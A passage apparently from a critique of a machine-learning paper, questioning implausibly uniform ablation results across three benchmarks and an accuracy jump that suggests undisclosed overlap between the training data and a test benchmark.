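Several results are also suspiciously regular. Replacing the exponential mask with the AND-mask lowers the score by exactly 2.1 points on each of three benchmarks. Leaving out the projection back to LoRA lowers it by exactly 3.2 points on each, and using unmatched problems lowers it by exactly 5.8. The reported variation between random seeds is about half a point. With noise of that size, the drops on the three benchmarks would match to a tenth of a point in only about one of 200 comparisons, even if the true drops were identical.

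In another test, the researchers let variants of the same problem appear in both the training and test parts of the matched dataset. Accuracy on the Advanced Reasoning Benchmark rose to 89.2%, above the 88.7% of GPT-4.5, the student's teacher. How the matched dataset is split should hardly affect accuracy on a separate benchmark, so the dataset and the benchmark probably overlap in a way the paper does not describe. Measuring the mask's contribution would require training every method on the same matched problems and testing it on a subject absent from them.
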